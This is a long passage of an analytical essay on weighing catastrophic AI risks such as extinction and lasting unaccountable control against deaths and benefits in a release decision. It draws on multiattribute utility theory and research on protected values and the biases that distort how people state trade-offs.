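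So a great deal depends on whether future people count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now and leaves the wider view for later work. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. If it goes well, they have 1,400 years, because medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

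(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the cut-off would be about 33%. Most people would be appalled by either gamble. But the model shows that the life expectancy of people alive today can't justify a near-absolute priority for avoiding extinction. The justification has to come from future generations or Ord's other reasons.

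Stefánsson's 2021 paper offers a compromise that allows people to risk a catastrophe only for a large enough gain. For example, suppose ten outcomes are ranked from worst to best, only the worst counts as a catastrophe, and the gain must span at least seven ranks. A society at the third rank could gamble on reaching the tenth, but one at the ninth could not. A developer might similarly accept a small chance of lasting control to cure most diseases, but not to launch six months sooner.

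### How good a surviving future would be

Strict priority can also be a poor rule for people who care most about the long-term future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss this century from the value of the future if it does. In his illustration, the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving future has 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

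The illustration compares complete solutions to the two problems, but nobody has one for either. MacAskill grants that it is less clear how to improve the far future, so he claims only that the two tasks have roughly similar priority.

Forethought describes a choice in which maxipok picks the worse option. Terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce that to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. The effect of forming the government has two parts:

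change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the world government and 1 means with it. If *K*₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 through survival, which is the only part that matters under Maxipok, and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 0.04.

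The rule would still work if almost every possible future were either excellent or close to worthless, because the second part would then hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this assumption Dichotomy in *Against Maxipok* and argue that the rule depends on it. Forethought finds it implausible. An immortal dictator could use power for almost anything, good or bad, and groups with different values might divide the world's resources among themselves, so many futures would fall somewhere in between. In the release decision, strict priority would ignore the permanent loss of self-government in one country if that didn't count as an existential catastrophe, but a finite weight could include it.

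### Rights and legitimate government

People can also refuse to trade self-government for medicine without thinking about the far future. A score adds up gains across people, so a small benefit to each of a billion customers can outweigh the loss of liberty for a few thousand others. Those who believe in fundamental rights reply that each person has claims that others may not override just because the total is higher. A say in who governs is plausibly one of these claims. A company that took unaccountable control would wrong the people it ruled even if it made them healthier, because they never authorised its rule and couldn't end it.

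Many philosophers accept a weaker principle, that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. *AI in Public Decision-Making* (de Fine Licht and Folland, 2025) applies this principle to public bodies. Harm may still be permissible if the person deserves it or has given informed consent, or if it is necessary to prevent a greater harm. The people whom lasting control would affect do not deserve the risk and have not agreed to it, so a developer would have to show that taking the risk prevents a greater harm. Preventing a delay in medicine might qualify, since patients die while they wait, but increasing profits would not.

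A developer can easily obey a ban on seizing power, because it can always refrain. But a ban on creating any risk that somebody will seize power would exclude all three options in the release decision, since each carries some risk of lasting control. So anyone who treats self-government as a right still has to say how much risk to it a developer may impose, because the right itself doesn't specify an amount.

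### Losses that nobody can rank

A panel might refuse to set an exchange rate because it thinks no correct rate exists. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) adopts a common definition, under which two things are incommensurable if it is not determinately true that one is better or that they are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* did much to establish the idea, thought that refusing certain comparisons is part of some relationships, so that a person willing to put a price on a friendship doesn't really have that friendship.

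Making one loss slightly worse can show whether two losses are equal or incommensurable. Suppose a panel can't say whether a million deaths would be worse than the permanent loss of self-government. If the two were exactly equal, one more death would make the deaths the worse loss. If the panel still can't say which is worse after 1,000 deaths are added, the two were not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can still compare such losses, because the losses may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

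None of this supports strict priority, because if nobody can rank the two losses, nobody can say that self-government always comes first. But it does count against using a single weight, and the panel could use a range instead. For lesser conflicts, de Fine Licht recommends removing any option that is worse than another under every plausible interpretation of the values involved. In the release decision, with the other exchange rates fixed, this removes internal use, which ranks last even if lasting control is given no weight and does worse still with any positive weight. The ranking of general release and vetted access reverses when lasting control is weighted at about 1.33 million deaths. A panel that would say only that lasting control is worse than 100,000 deaths and less bad than 100 million could therefore reject internal use, but it couldn't choose between the other two.

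### How firmly people refuse

People often refuse to make such trades and resent being asked to. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive to be asked what their children or their loyalty to their country are worth in money. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a child's life-saving transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who then saved the child, but they thought more of an administrator who took longer when the choice was between two children. A developer that published an exchange rate between deaths and self-government should expect some of the same hostility.

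Baron and Spranca call values of this kind "protected" in *Protected Values* (1997) and propose that they come more from rules about actions than from concern about results. Ritov and Baron tested this idea in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) by asking, for example, whether people would cause the extinction of two species to save 20. Someone who cared only about how many species survived would say yes, but people who treated species as a protected value were more reluctant than others to cause an extinction themselves. This finding fits a limit on what a developer may do much better than it fits maxipok, under which only results matter.

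In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner tested how absolute these refusals are. They asked 50 students about 13 actions, including cutting down an old-growth forest and dumping a factory's trash in a river. In 57% of their answers, the students said that no benefit could be great enough to justify the action. The interviewer then told them to try to think of a benefit that would be. The students thought of one for about half of their refusals, but they withdrew only about 10% of all refusals. In a later online experiment, some participants had to look for exceptions to half of their answers. Refusals on those questions fell from 48% to 34%, but barely changed on the others.

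Another of their experiments put protected values in conflict. Participants imagined being president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected programmes, they called neither cut morally wrong. Refusals also became less common when the harm was smaller or less likely. Berman and Kupor (2020) similarly found that people became much more willing to do more harm for a greater benefit when they could not avoid doing some harm. The release decision is similar because every option has some chance of ending in lasting control.

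Most of Baron and Leshner's participants were students, and none of them had to consider losing self-government for good. Still, the results suggest that people who say "never" sometimes just haven't thought of an exception yet. A panel should ask its members to look for exceptions before it treats a refusal as final. They may not find any, since most of the participants' refusals didn't change when challenged.

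### What a refusal costs

In the essay on terrorism, Keeney calls unwillingness to make trade-offs an error. When values such as free speech and public safety conflict, the choice is how much of one to give up for how much of the other. Even people who consider free speech paramount accept that nobody may falsely shout "fire" in a crowded theatre, because the panic could kill people.

By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses to weigh lasting control still makes a trade. If it chooses general release over vetted access, it accepts 3,000 more expected deaths to reduce the chance of lasting control by 0.2 percentage points. Considering those two rows alone, it acts as if a certainty of lasting control were at least as bad as 1.5 million deaths.

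The arithmetic is correct, but the developer need not have based its decision on the figure. A court that excludes confessions that police got by torture will sometimes free a guilty person. An economist could estimate how many crimes the rule allows for each act of torture it prevents. But the judges never chose that ratio, and they would still exclude the confessions if the estimate doubled.

When fundamental values conflict, de Fine Licht relies on a fair procedure to justify the result. In such a procedure, officials publish their reasons, include the people affected, consider only what is relevant and allow appeals. They may deliberate and then vote. A limit on the chance of lasting control could get its authority this way, without prior agreement on how many deaths self-government is worth. Keeney's arithmetic should still be part of the deliberation, because people can't fairly accept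 a limit without being told what they would give up for it.

### A ceiling on lasting control

Suppose such a procedure leads to a ceiling of 0.5% on the chance of lasting control. Internal use exceeds the ceiling, at 0.9%, so the developer rules it out. The developer can then compare general release and vetted access by their scores, which put vetted access narrowly ahead.

The ceiling changes nothing for a developer that uses those weights, because internal use already had the lowest score. A developer that counts only deaths would have picked internal use, but under the ceiling it has to choose vetted access, accepting 1,000 more expected deaths to reduce the risk of lasting control by half a percentage point.

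The control row should keep its weight even when the risk is below the ceiling. If the developer dropped the row once both options had passed, it would have no reason to reduce the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%. The lead of vetted access over general release would also grow from less than $7 billion to about $27 billion, only because the developer had stopped counting a risk that is twice as high under vetted access.

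With a ceiling, as with strict priority, a small change in an estimate can change which option is chosen. If forecasters raised their estimate for vetted access from 0.4% to 0.6%, only general release would remain, and the developer would have to choose the option with the most deaths. The developer can't remove this sensitivity, but it can decide in advance how many independent forecasters must put an option below the ceiling, so that it can't pick the convenient forecast afterwards.

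Small risks can also add up across decisions. Ten releases, each with an independent 0.4% chance of leading to lasting control, would all pass, but the chance that at least one of them leads to it would be 3.9%. Stefánsson describes the same difficulty with chemicals, where a precautionary rule may allow each one and forbid the whole set. A regulator could avoid this by setting one ceiling on the total risk from all frontier models over a decade and dividing it among releases.

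### Matching the treatment to the outcome

No AI outcome is well suited to strict priority. Extinction comes closest because it has the clearest boundary, but even there a large finite weight avoids letting immeasurable differences decide. The other treatments each suit some outcomes:

| Outcome | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deliberately helps someone seize power | Flat ban | The developer can always refrain |
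| Extinction, or lasting and unaccountable control | Ceiling, with a large weight below it | Nobody can reverse the loss, but every option has some risk of it |
| Deaths and injuries from attacks and accidents | Weight | The options differ in how many they cause, and fewer is always better |
| Hardship and benefits forgone | Weight | Governments can compensate many of those who lose, and delayed products can still arrive |
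| Weaker safety norms | Small weight, as a proxy | The later harm is too uncertain to support a firm limit |

A temporary loss of control is harder to classify. If people would almost certainly regain control within a year, giving the loss a weight is enough. But a group that can't be removed for a year could use that time to make its position permanent, and forecasters should count that possibility towards the ceiling. While in power, the group could also decide who received the new medicines, which would make them worth less to everyone it left out.

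## Whether the measures can be weighed independently

The additive formula assigns a cured disease the same number of points whoever is in charge, so it can't account for medicine being worth less under rulers who can withhold it. Adding is valid only for people whose preferences meet certain independence conditions, which analysts test with interview questions.

### Trade-offs that stay the same

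Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls two attributes preferentially independent of the rest if people's trade-offs between the two don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. In the release decision, one death counts the same as $10 million of benefits forgone. An analyst could ask a panel member how much benefit they would give up to save 1,000 lives if nobody lost a job, and again if there were two million person-years of unemployment. Most people would probably answer $10 billion both times.

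The analyst would then change the control row so that a small group has taken lasting control and will keep most of the benefits for itself. The same panel member might now give up $50 billion to save the 1,000 lives, because most people would not receive the money anyway. That answer would violate preferential independence, because the amount of benefits the panel member would give up to prevent deaths depends on who holds power.

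### Gambles on one outcome

Utility independence is a similar condition for choices that involve chance. An attribute is utility independent if people's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are held fixed.

To test for it, the analyst looks for a certainty equivalent, the certain result that a person finds as good or bad as a gamble. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, recommend asking for this at three equally spaced levels of another attribute. A panel member might consider an equal chance of no deaths and 10,000 deaths, and name the certain toll that would be just as bad, first with no unemployment, then with one million person-years of unemployment, and then with two million. If the answer stays at about 5,000, the member's preferences about gambles on deaths don't depend on unemployment. The analyst then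 asks about gambles on unemployment at three levels of deaths.

Benefits and control might fail this test. Under a government that voters can remove, someone might value a 50% chance of $100 billion in benefits, with nothing otherwise, as much as a certain $45 billion. Under permanent rulers, the same person might value that gamble only as much as a certain $25 billion, because nobody could make the rulers help if it failed.

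But the condition allows the benefits to be worth less under permanent rulers, as long as all amounts lose value in the same proportion. Someone who thinks every dollar of benefits is worth a fifth as much once control is lost would still name $45 billion, because the gamble and the certain amount both fall to a fifth of their value.

### Gambles on two outcomes

Adding scores under uncertainty requires a stronger condition, additive independence. People who meet it care only about the separate probabilities for each attribute and not about which results occur together. A coin toss can test this for control and welfare, where welfare means how well people live:

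| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched gamble | People keep control and welfare is high | People lose control and welfare is low |
| Mixed gamble | People keep control and welfare is low | People lose control and welfare is high |

Both gambles offer a 50% chance of keeping control and a 50% chance of high welfare, so any additive model scores them equally. Stewart (2005), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in MCDA*, sees no compelling reason for a person to be indifferent between gambles like these. Someone might prefer the mixed gamble because it always delivers one of the two good outcomes. If the two attributes were benefits to rival social groups, the matched gamble might seem better because the groups would win or lose together. With control and welfare, people might choose the matched gamble because wealth does more for those who can decide how to use it.

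For a full test, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest taking three or four equally spaced levels of each attribute and offering the person pairs of gambles built from them. If the analyst has already found that each attribute is utility independent of the other, one pair is enough, provided the person cares about the difference between the levels in it.

The interview grows fairly slowly as attributes are added. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, which applies the method to six attributes of a plan for Mexico City's airports, needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes. For the four rows of the release decision, the analyst could make four checks. Three are that the trade-off between deaths and each other row doesn't depend on the levels of the remaining two. The fourth is that preferences between gambles on deaths don't depend on the levels of the other three rows. If all four checks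 succeed, the right formula is either additive or multiplicative.

People without technical training can answer such questions. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney interviewed a nurse with a liberal arts degree and no scientific training who ordered the blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He confirmed utility independence between running short of blood and letting it go out of date, and built a formula that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. But the nurse dealt with both problems in her job, and nobody on an AI panel has comparable experience of losing self-government.

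### The multiplicative model

When the attributes are utility independent but not additively independent, the analyst can use the multiplicative model. Abdellaoui and Gonzales trace its two-attribute form to Peter Fishburn's work in 1965 and to Keeney and Raiffa's book:

1 + *KU* = (1 + *Kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *Kk*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *Kk*ₙ*u*ₙ)

- *U* is the total score, from 0 when every attribute is at its worst level to 1 when every attribute is at its best.
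- *u*₁ is the score for the first attribute alone, from 0 to 1. Unlike the converted levels in the additive formula, it comes from choices between gambles, so it includes the person's attitude to risk.
- *k*₁ is the total score when the first attribute is at its best level and all the others are at their worst.
- *n* is the number of attributes, and *u*₂, *k*₂ and so on have the same meanings for the others.
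- *K* is a single constant for how the attributes interact. The analyst calculates it from the *k* values, using the fact that *U* must equal 1 when every *u* equals 1.

If the *k* values sum to 1, *K* is 0 and the model becomes additive. If they sum to less than 1, *K* is positive and the attributes are complements, so improving one is worth more when the others are at good levels. If they sum to more than 1, *K* is between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes, so improving one is worth less when the others are at good levels.

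### Control and welfare

Suppose *u*₁ is 1 if people keep control and 0 if they lose it, while *u*₂ is welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. To find *k*₁, the analyst describes a world where people keep control but welfare is at its lowest. The panel then chooses between having that world for certain and taking a gamble that gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. If the panel is indifferent when the best result has a 50% chance, *k*₁ is 0.5. The analyst repeats the question for a world where people lose control but welfare is at its highest. If the panel is indifferent when the best result has a 10% chance, *k*₂ is 0.1.

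With two attributes, *K* has a simple formula:

*K* = [1 − (*k*₁ + *k*₂)] ÷ (*k*₁*k*₂) = (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.05 = 8

Putting these values into the model gives 1 + 8*U* = (1 + 4*u*₁)(1 + 0.8*u*₂), which simplifies to:

*U* = 0.5*u*₁ + 0.1*u*₂ + 0.4*u*₁*u*₂

The last term is the interaction between control and welfare. Because of it, raising welfare from 0 to 1 is worth 0.5 (0.1 + 0.4) if people keep control, but only 0.1 if they lose it. The panel is still far from giving control strict priority. Starting from secure control and the lowest welfare, it would accept up to about a 56% chance of losing control in return for the highest welfare.

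The formula applies only within the range of outcomes the panel considered. Suppose the analyst later adds a crueller dictatorship and places it below the old worst level, at *u*₁ = −0.3. The full welfare gain would then be worth 0.1 − 0.12, or −0.02, so making people better off would lower the score. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that when scores have no upper or lower limit, only the additive form avoids such reversals. The analyst should instead make the crueller regime the new zero and repeat the interview.

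### What an additive score would get wrong

An additive model uses a single weight for welfare, but the panel values the full gain in welfare at 0.5 in one situation and 0.1 in the other, so the weight depends on how the analyst asks. Swing weighting normally starts from the worst levels, where gaining control is worth 0.5 and gaining welfare is worth 0.1. Adjusted to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.83 for control and 0.17 for welfare. If the analyst started from the best levels and asked about losses instead, losing control would reduce the value by 0.9 and losing welfare would reduce it by 0.5, which gives weights of about 0.64 and 0.36. Welfare's weight would more than double even though the panel's judgments were the same.

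This can change a decision. Suppose two plans for developing AI offer different chances of keeping control, and each leads to the same welfare whether people keep it or not:

| | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people keep control | 95% | 80% |
| Welfare | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Multiplicative score** | **0.715** | **0.778** |
| Additive score, weights from the worst levels | 0.875 | 0.817 |
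| Additive score, weights from the best levels | 0.789 | 0.836 |

The multiplicative score represents the panel's own answers, and it ranks the ambitious plan higher. The additive score with the usual swing weights ranks the cautious plan higher, because those weights give welfare the value it would have if people had already lost control, although people will probably keep control under either plan. Weights measured from the best levels give the right choice here, but they would overvalue welfare in a decision where people were likely to lose control.

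### Linked events and linked preferences

In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney (1976) separates an impact model, which predicts what may happen and how likely it is, from a preference model, which describes how desirable each result would be. People often mix the two when they explain why one AI risk makes another worse.

Mass unemployment, for example, might make a seizure of power more likely by weakening support for elected governments. This link between events belongs in the impact model. Suppose vetted access has a 10% chance of causing severe economic disruption, and the chance of lasting control is 2.2% with the disruption and 0.2% without it. The overall chance is (10% × 2.2%) + (90% × 0.2%) = 0.4%, the same figure as in the release decision. If a retraining programme halved the chance of disruption, the chance of lasting control would fall to 0.3%. At the existing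 exchange rates, that reduction is worth $10 billion, without any change to the weight on unemployment. A panel that also raised that weight because unemployment can lead to coups would count the risk of coups twice.

The analyst can separate the two kinds of link by asking panel members to take some facts as given. A member who worries about unemployment could suppose they knew that nobody would seize power, then say whether a year out of work still seems as bad. If it seems less bad, part of the worry was about coups, and the forecasters should handle that part.

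How much people value one outcome can depend on another, even when the two events are independent. If one coin toss decided whether people kept control and another decided whether scientists cured cancer, the cure would still be worth more if people kept control, because they could make sure they received it.

An interaction term also makes forecasting harder. As Stewart explains, an additive model needs only the separate probabilities for each attribute. With the panel's interaction term, the matched gamble scores 0.5 and the mixed gamble 0.3, while two separate coin tosses would score 0.4. So forecasters would have to estimate how likely high welfare and lost control are to occur together, as well as how likely each is.

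### When adding is good enough

Researchers have tested the additive model by simulating decision makers with known preferences and checking how well the model recovers their rankings. In *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995), adding the scores changed the rankings very little, while mistakes in scoring the separate attributes mattered much more. Stewart reviewed simulations in which the true preferences were multiplicative and described the errors from adding as "generally extremely small". Treating a curved preference as a straight line caused larger errors.

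Durbach and Stewart tested something even closer to the release decision in *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty*. They replaced each attribute's range of possible results with its average, then added the scores. This generally worked acceptably, but some simplified models did badly when preferences were extremely curved. So a panel that worries about rare, enormous death tolls should probably examine the assumption that harm rises in proportion to deaths before it adds any interaction terms.

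These results don't cover every kind of dependence. The invented decision makers in *Robustness of additive value function methods in MCDM* (1996) had additive preferences, so its favourable results concern faults such as missing criteria and inconsistent answers. Preferences that follow the multiplicative model still satisfy preferential independence, and Stewart reports that violating that condition can cause substantial errors. The panel member who would give up five times as much benefit to save a life under permanent rulers has preferences that violate it.

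The release decision shows that even this kind of dependence can be harmless. Suppose benefits are worth a fifth as much if people have lost control, and that benefits and loss of control are otherwise unrelated. Compared with internal use, general release brings $100 billion in extra benefits and has a 0.2% chance of lasting loss of control, so its value falls by 0.2% × 80% × $100 billion, or $160 million. Vetted access brings $80 billion with a 0.4% chance, so its value falls by about $256 million. Its lead of nearly $7 billion over general release therefore shrinks by only about $100 million.

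The effect is small because the chance of losing control is below 1% and the benefits come from a single model. A government deciding how fast to allow superintelligence could face a much larger chance of losing control, and the benefits could include cures for most diseases. Adding the scores could easily give the wrong answer in that choice, as with the cautious and ambitious plans.

### Which pairs need an interaction term

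Using the multiplicative model for all the rows would make every pair of attributes interact in the same direction, because the model has only one *K*. If control and benefits are complements, *K* is positive, and deaths and benefits must be complements too, whether or not the panel thinks they are. The multilinear model avoids this by giving every combination of attributes its own constant, but four attributes require 15 constants. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem that used this model for three attributes of a safe aircraft landing. Twenty US Air Force pilots each chose one situation from each of 40 pairs, and their choices matched the formula well enough to satisfy the researchers. For four or more attributes, Keeney and Raiffa advise analysts to use only the additive and multiplicative models. Stewart found few reported applications even of the multiplicative one.

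A panel can instead add most of the rows and include one interaction term where it matters most. The best candidate is the interaction between control and benefits, because permanent rulers could withhold the benefits or take them back.

Extinction interacts even more strongly with the other measures. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, uses the term "attribute dominance" for cases where one attribute at its worst level makes the whole outcome as bad as possible, regardless of the others. An example is a cancer patient who considers an outcome worthless if either health or living standards are at the minimum. Similarly, if everyone died, new medicines and full employment would be worth nothing. But the additive score needs no correction for this in the release decision. At $10 million per death, eight billion deaths count as $80 quadrillion,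 so wrongly including $100 billion of benefits in an extinction outcome makes no practical difference.

Hardship and government support are substitutes, since losing a job hurts less when generous payments replace the wages. The panel can account for this by changing the attribute instead of the formula, an approach that Abbas credits to Keeney. Measuring household income after government support, for example, already includes the payments. Similarly, if the benefits row counted only what reaches ordinary people, that could remove much of the interaction between control and benefits. An interaction term would then only need to cover what remains, such as the fear that rulers will later take the benefits away.

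Safety norms need no interaction term because they are a means, and their link to accidents belongs in the forecasts. The interaction between welfare and control should also leave out deaths. If the panel included deaths in "welfare" and used the numbers above, a life lost under permanent rulers would count only a fifth as much as one lost under an elected government.

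## Whether people can state trade-offs reliably

Even the right formula can produce a meaningless score, because its numbers come from people's answers. A panel member who is indifferent at a 50% chance today might say 40% tomorrow, or when the question is worded differently. Psychologists have tested such answers for about fifty years and have found errors both in how people set weights and in the earlier step of listing what matters.

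### Objectives people forget

In 2008, Bond and colleagues asked 62 MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of 28 and marked the ones they had already thought of. On average they ticked 13.6 items and had thought of only 6 of them. Seven in ten had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and one in ten had missed the most important one.

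To test whether people missed objectives because they hadn't tried hard enough, the researchers in another of the studies gave 28 students who were choosing a summer internship a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. On average, the students still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. Some days afterwards they rated each objective's importance from 1 to 9, and the ones they had missed averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed. The researchers had also included an objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees. It averaged 2.9, so the students weren't just approving whatever they saw.

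Executives did no better at listing their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of a new software company for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The average executive had named 14, and only one had named more than half, yet the group agreed that the full list described the company's objectives.

Bond and colleagues concede that their findings don't prove that people with longer lists of objectives make better decisions. But if a developer's chief executive writes the list alone, the developer will probably give no weight to several things the chief executive cares about.

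### Getting a longer list

Two years later, Bond and colleagues looked for remedies. They first asked students why they had missed so many objectives in choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said that they had focused too narrowly, and just over a third said that they hadn't thought hard enough. In the main experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six instructions:

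| Instruction | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |

Students were warned that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much. This warning alone raised the number of objectives they added fivefold. The students considered the added objectives about as important as the original ones, so they hadn't padded their lists to reach a target. Giving them category names as well as the warning seemed to help a little more, but the difference could easily be chance.

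Showing people examples can make them overlook more objectives. In a separate experiment with 158 MBA students, some saw four sample objectives before they started. They later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help, probably because the samples held their attention. Students who started with category names wrote longer lists but missed just as many objectives as those without help. An AI panel that starts with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples might find it harder to think of power concentration. Its members should follow Keeney's advice to list objectives alone and then double the list, and only afterwards look at anyone else's list of AI harms.

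### Two ways to ask for a weight

Once the list is ready, the analyst can get weights through swing weighting or trade-off questions. Suppose Clara, a panel member, has to weigh deaths against lasting control.

With swing weighting, Clara gives 100 points to removing the 1% chance of lasting control and 80 to removing the 10,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance of lasting control therefore counts as much as 12,500 deaths (10,000 ÷ 0.8), and a 100% chance counts as much as 1.25 million.

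With trade-off questions, Clara compares whole futures instead of giving points. In one future, nobody dies, but the chance of lasting control is 1%. The other has 10,000 expected deaths and a lower chance of lasting control, which the analyst reduces step by step from 1% until Clara can't choose between the two. If she stops at 0.4%, cutting the chance by 0.6 percentage points is worth as much to her as preventing 10,000 deaths. At that rate, certain lasting control counts as much as about 1.67 million deaths.

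Both procedures measure the same thing, so Clara has contradicted herself. Her answers also favor different options, because they fall on either side of the 1.33 million deaths at which general release becomes better than vetted access.

Gaps like Clara's are common, and researchers can't easily say which answer to trust. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, 200 people weighted the consequences of nuclear waste sites by four methods, including swing weighting, trade-off questions and "pricing out" (stating what each change is worth in money). Trade-off answers were the least consistent with one another. The weights from pricing out differed from those of the other methods but were the closest to the weights given by managers at the US Department of Energy. The managers' weights were also judgements, so matching them doesn't show that a method is accurate.

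### Where the adjustment starts

Clara's answer may also depend on which outcome the analyst adjusts. The analyst started at a 1% chance of lasting control and lowered it. People who start from a given number tend to stay too close to it, an error called anchoring, so Clara may have settled too close to 1%. If so, she accepted too small a cut in that risk as a fair exchange for 10,000 lives, and her answer gives lasting control too much weight.

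Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* with 336 people choosing an imaginary apartment. The apartments differed in rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. Each person answered some trade-off questions by adjusting their most important attribute, and others by improving an attribute until the change was worth as much to them as moving their least important attribute from its worst level to its best.

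| Average weight | Adjusting the most important attribute | Comparing with the least important attribute | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle attribute | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important attribute | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Even these seemingly small shifts change the exchange rates. Suppose an AI panel ranked the swing in lasting control as most important and the swing in deaths second, with weights in the same proportions as these. Lasting control, if certain, would then count as much as about 2.2 million deaths under one set of questions and 1.7 million under the other. Some individuals' weights shifted far more than the averages did, and one person's weight for the middle attribute changed by 0.66.

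Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and fitting one set of weights to all the answers, so that the errors partly cancel. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The combined weights will usually fall between those fitted to each set of answers separately, and nobody knows what the respondents' true weights were, or whether they had any.

### Choosing and matching

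People also give more weight to the most important outcome when they choose between options than when they state how much of one thing would make up for another. The psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in 1988 with two road safety programmes. One would cost $55 million and result in 500 road deaths a year. The other would cost $12 million and result in 570. When people had to choose, about two-thirds preferred the programme with fewer deaths, which meant paying about $600,000 for each extra life saved. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Fewer than one in ten gave a figure that implied a preference for the programme with fewer deaths.

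One explanation is that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, while filling in a number makes people think about quantities. An AI panel could likewise choose internal use because it has the fewest expected deaths, then later that afternoon state exchange rates under which internal use ranks last.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that trade-off questions led to a higher weight on the most important attribute than swing weighting or direct ratings of importance did. This is consistent with what happened when people adjusted their most important attribute in the apartment experiment.

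### Ranges and numbers of lives

In his 1992 book, Keeney calls people's failure to adjust weights enough for the range of a scale "the most common critical mistake". *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects estimates of the size of this error. The index used to measure it equals 1 when people adjust a weight as much as the theory requires, and 0 when they don't adjust it at all. The average was 0.34 in the experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. In Fischer's experiments, it was 0.12 when people simply rated importance, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions.

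These differences are large enough to change which option ranks first in the release case. When the deaths scale doubled in the earlier example, its points should have risen from 100 to 200. A panel that made 62% of that change would give it 162 points, lowering the implied value of a death from $10 million to $8.1 million, and vetted access would still rank first. A panel that made only 12% of the change would give it 112 points, lowering the value to $5.6 million, and general release would rank first instead. This is another reason not to ask simply how important each outcome is.

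Monat concludes instead that if people resist changing their sense of importance, analysts should leave it alone and fix each scale's ends at the best and worst levels the person has known or can imagine, so that the weight always refers to the same range. This works for a family choosing a car, because buyers know roughly what cars cost. Nobody has a comparable feel for the chance that a small group takes lasting control, so a panel has no familiar worst case to use as the end of the scale.

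People find large numbers of deaths hard to value for a related reason. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease it treated killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 if the disease killed 290,000. Participants seem to have judged the institute by the share of deaths it would prevent. A panel that thought this way would value halving a toll of 6,000 about as much as halving a toll of six million.

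The analyst can avoid some of this by asking the panel what preventing 1,000 deaths is worth and then doing the multiplication. This method assumes every death counts equally, so the panel should agree to that principle before it sees the total.

### Splitting one outcome into several

Developers often divide misuse into biological, chemical and cyber risks but leave loss of control as a single item. If a panel then weights each item, this division may change the result. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives, described with three to six attributes in total. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from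 judgements of whole options.

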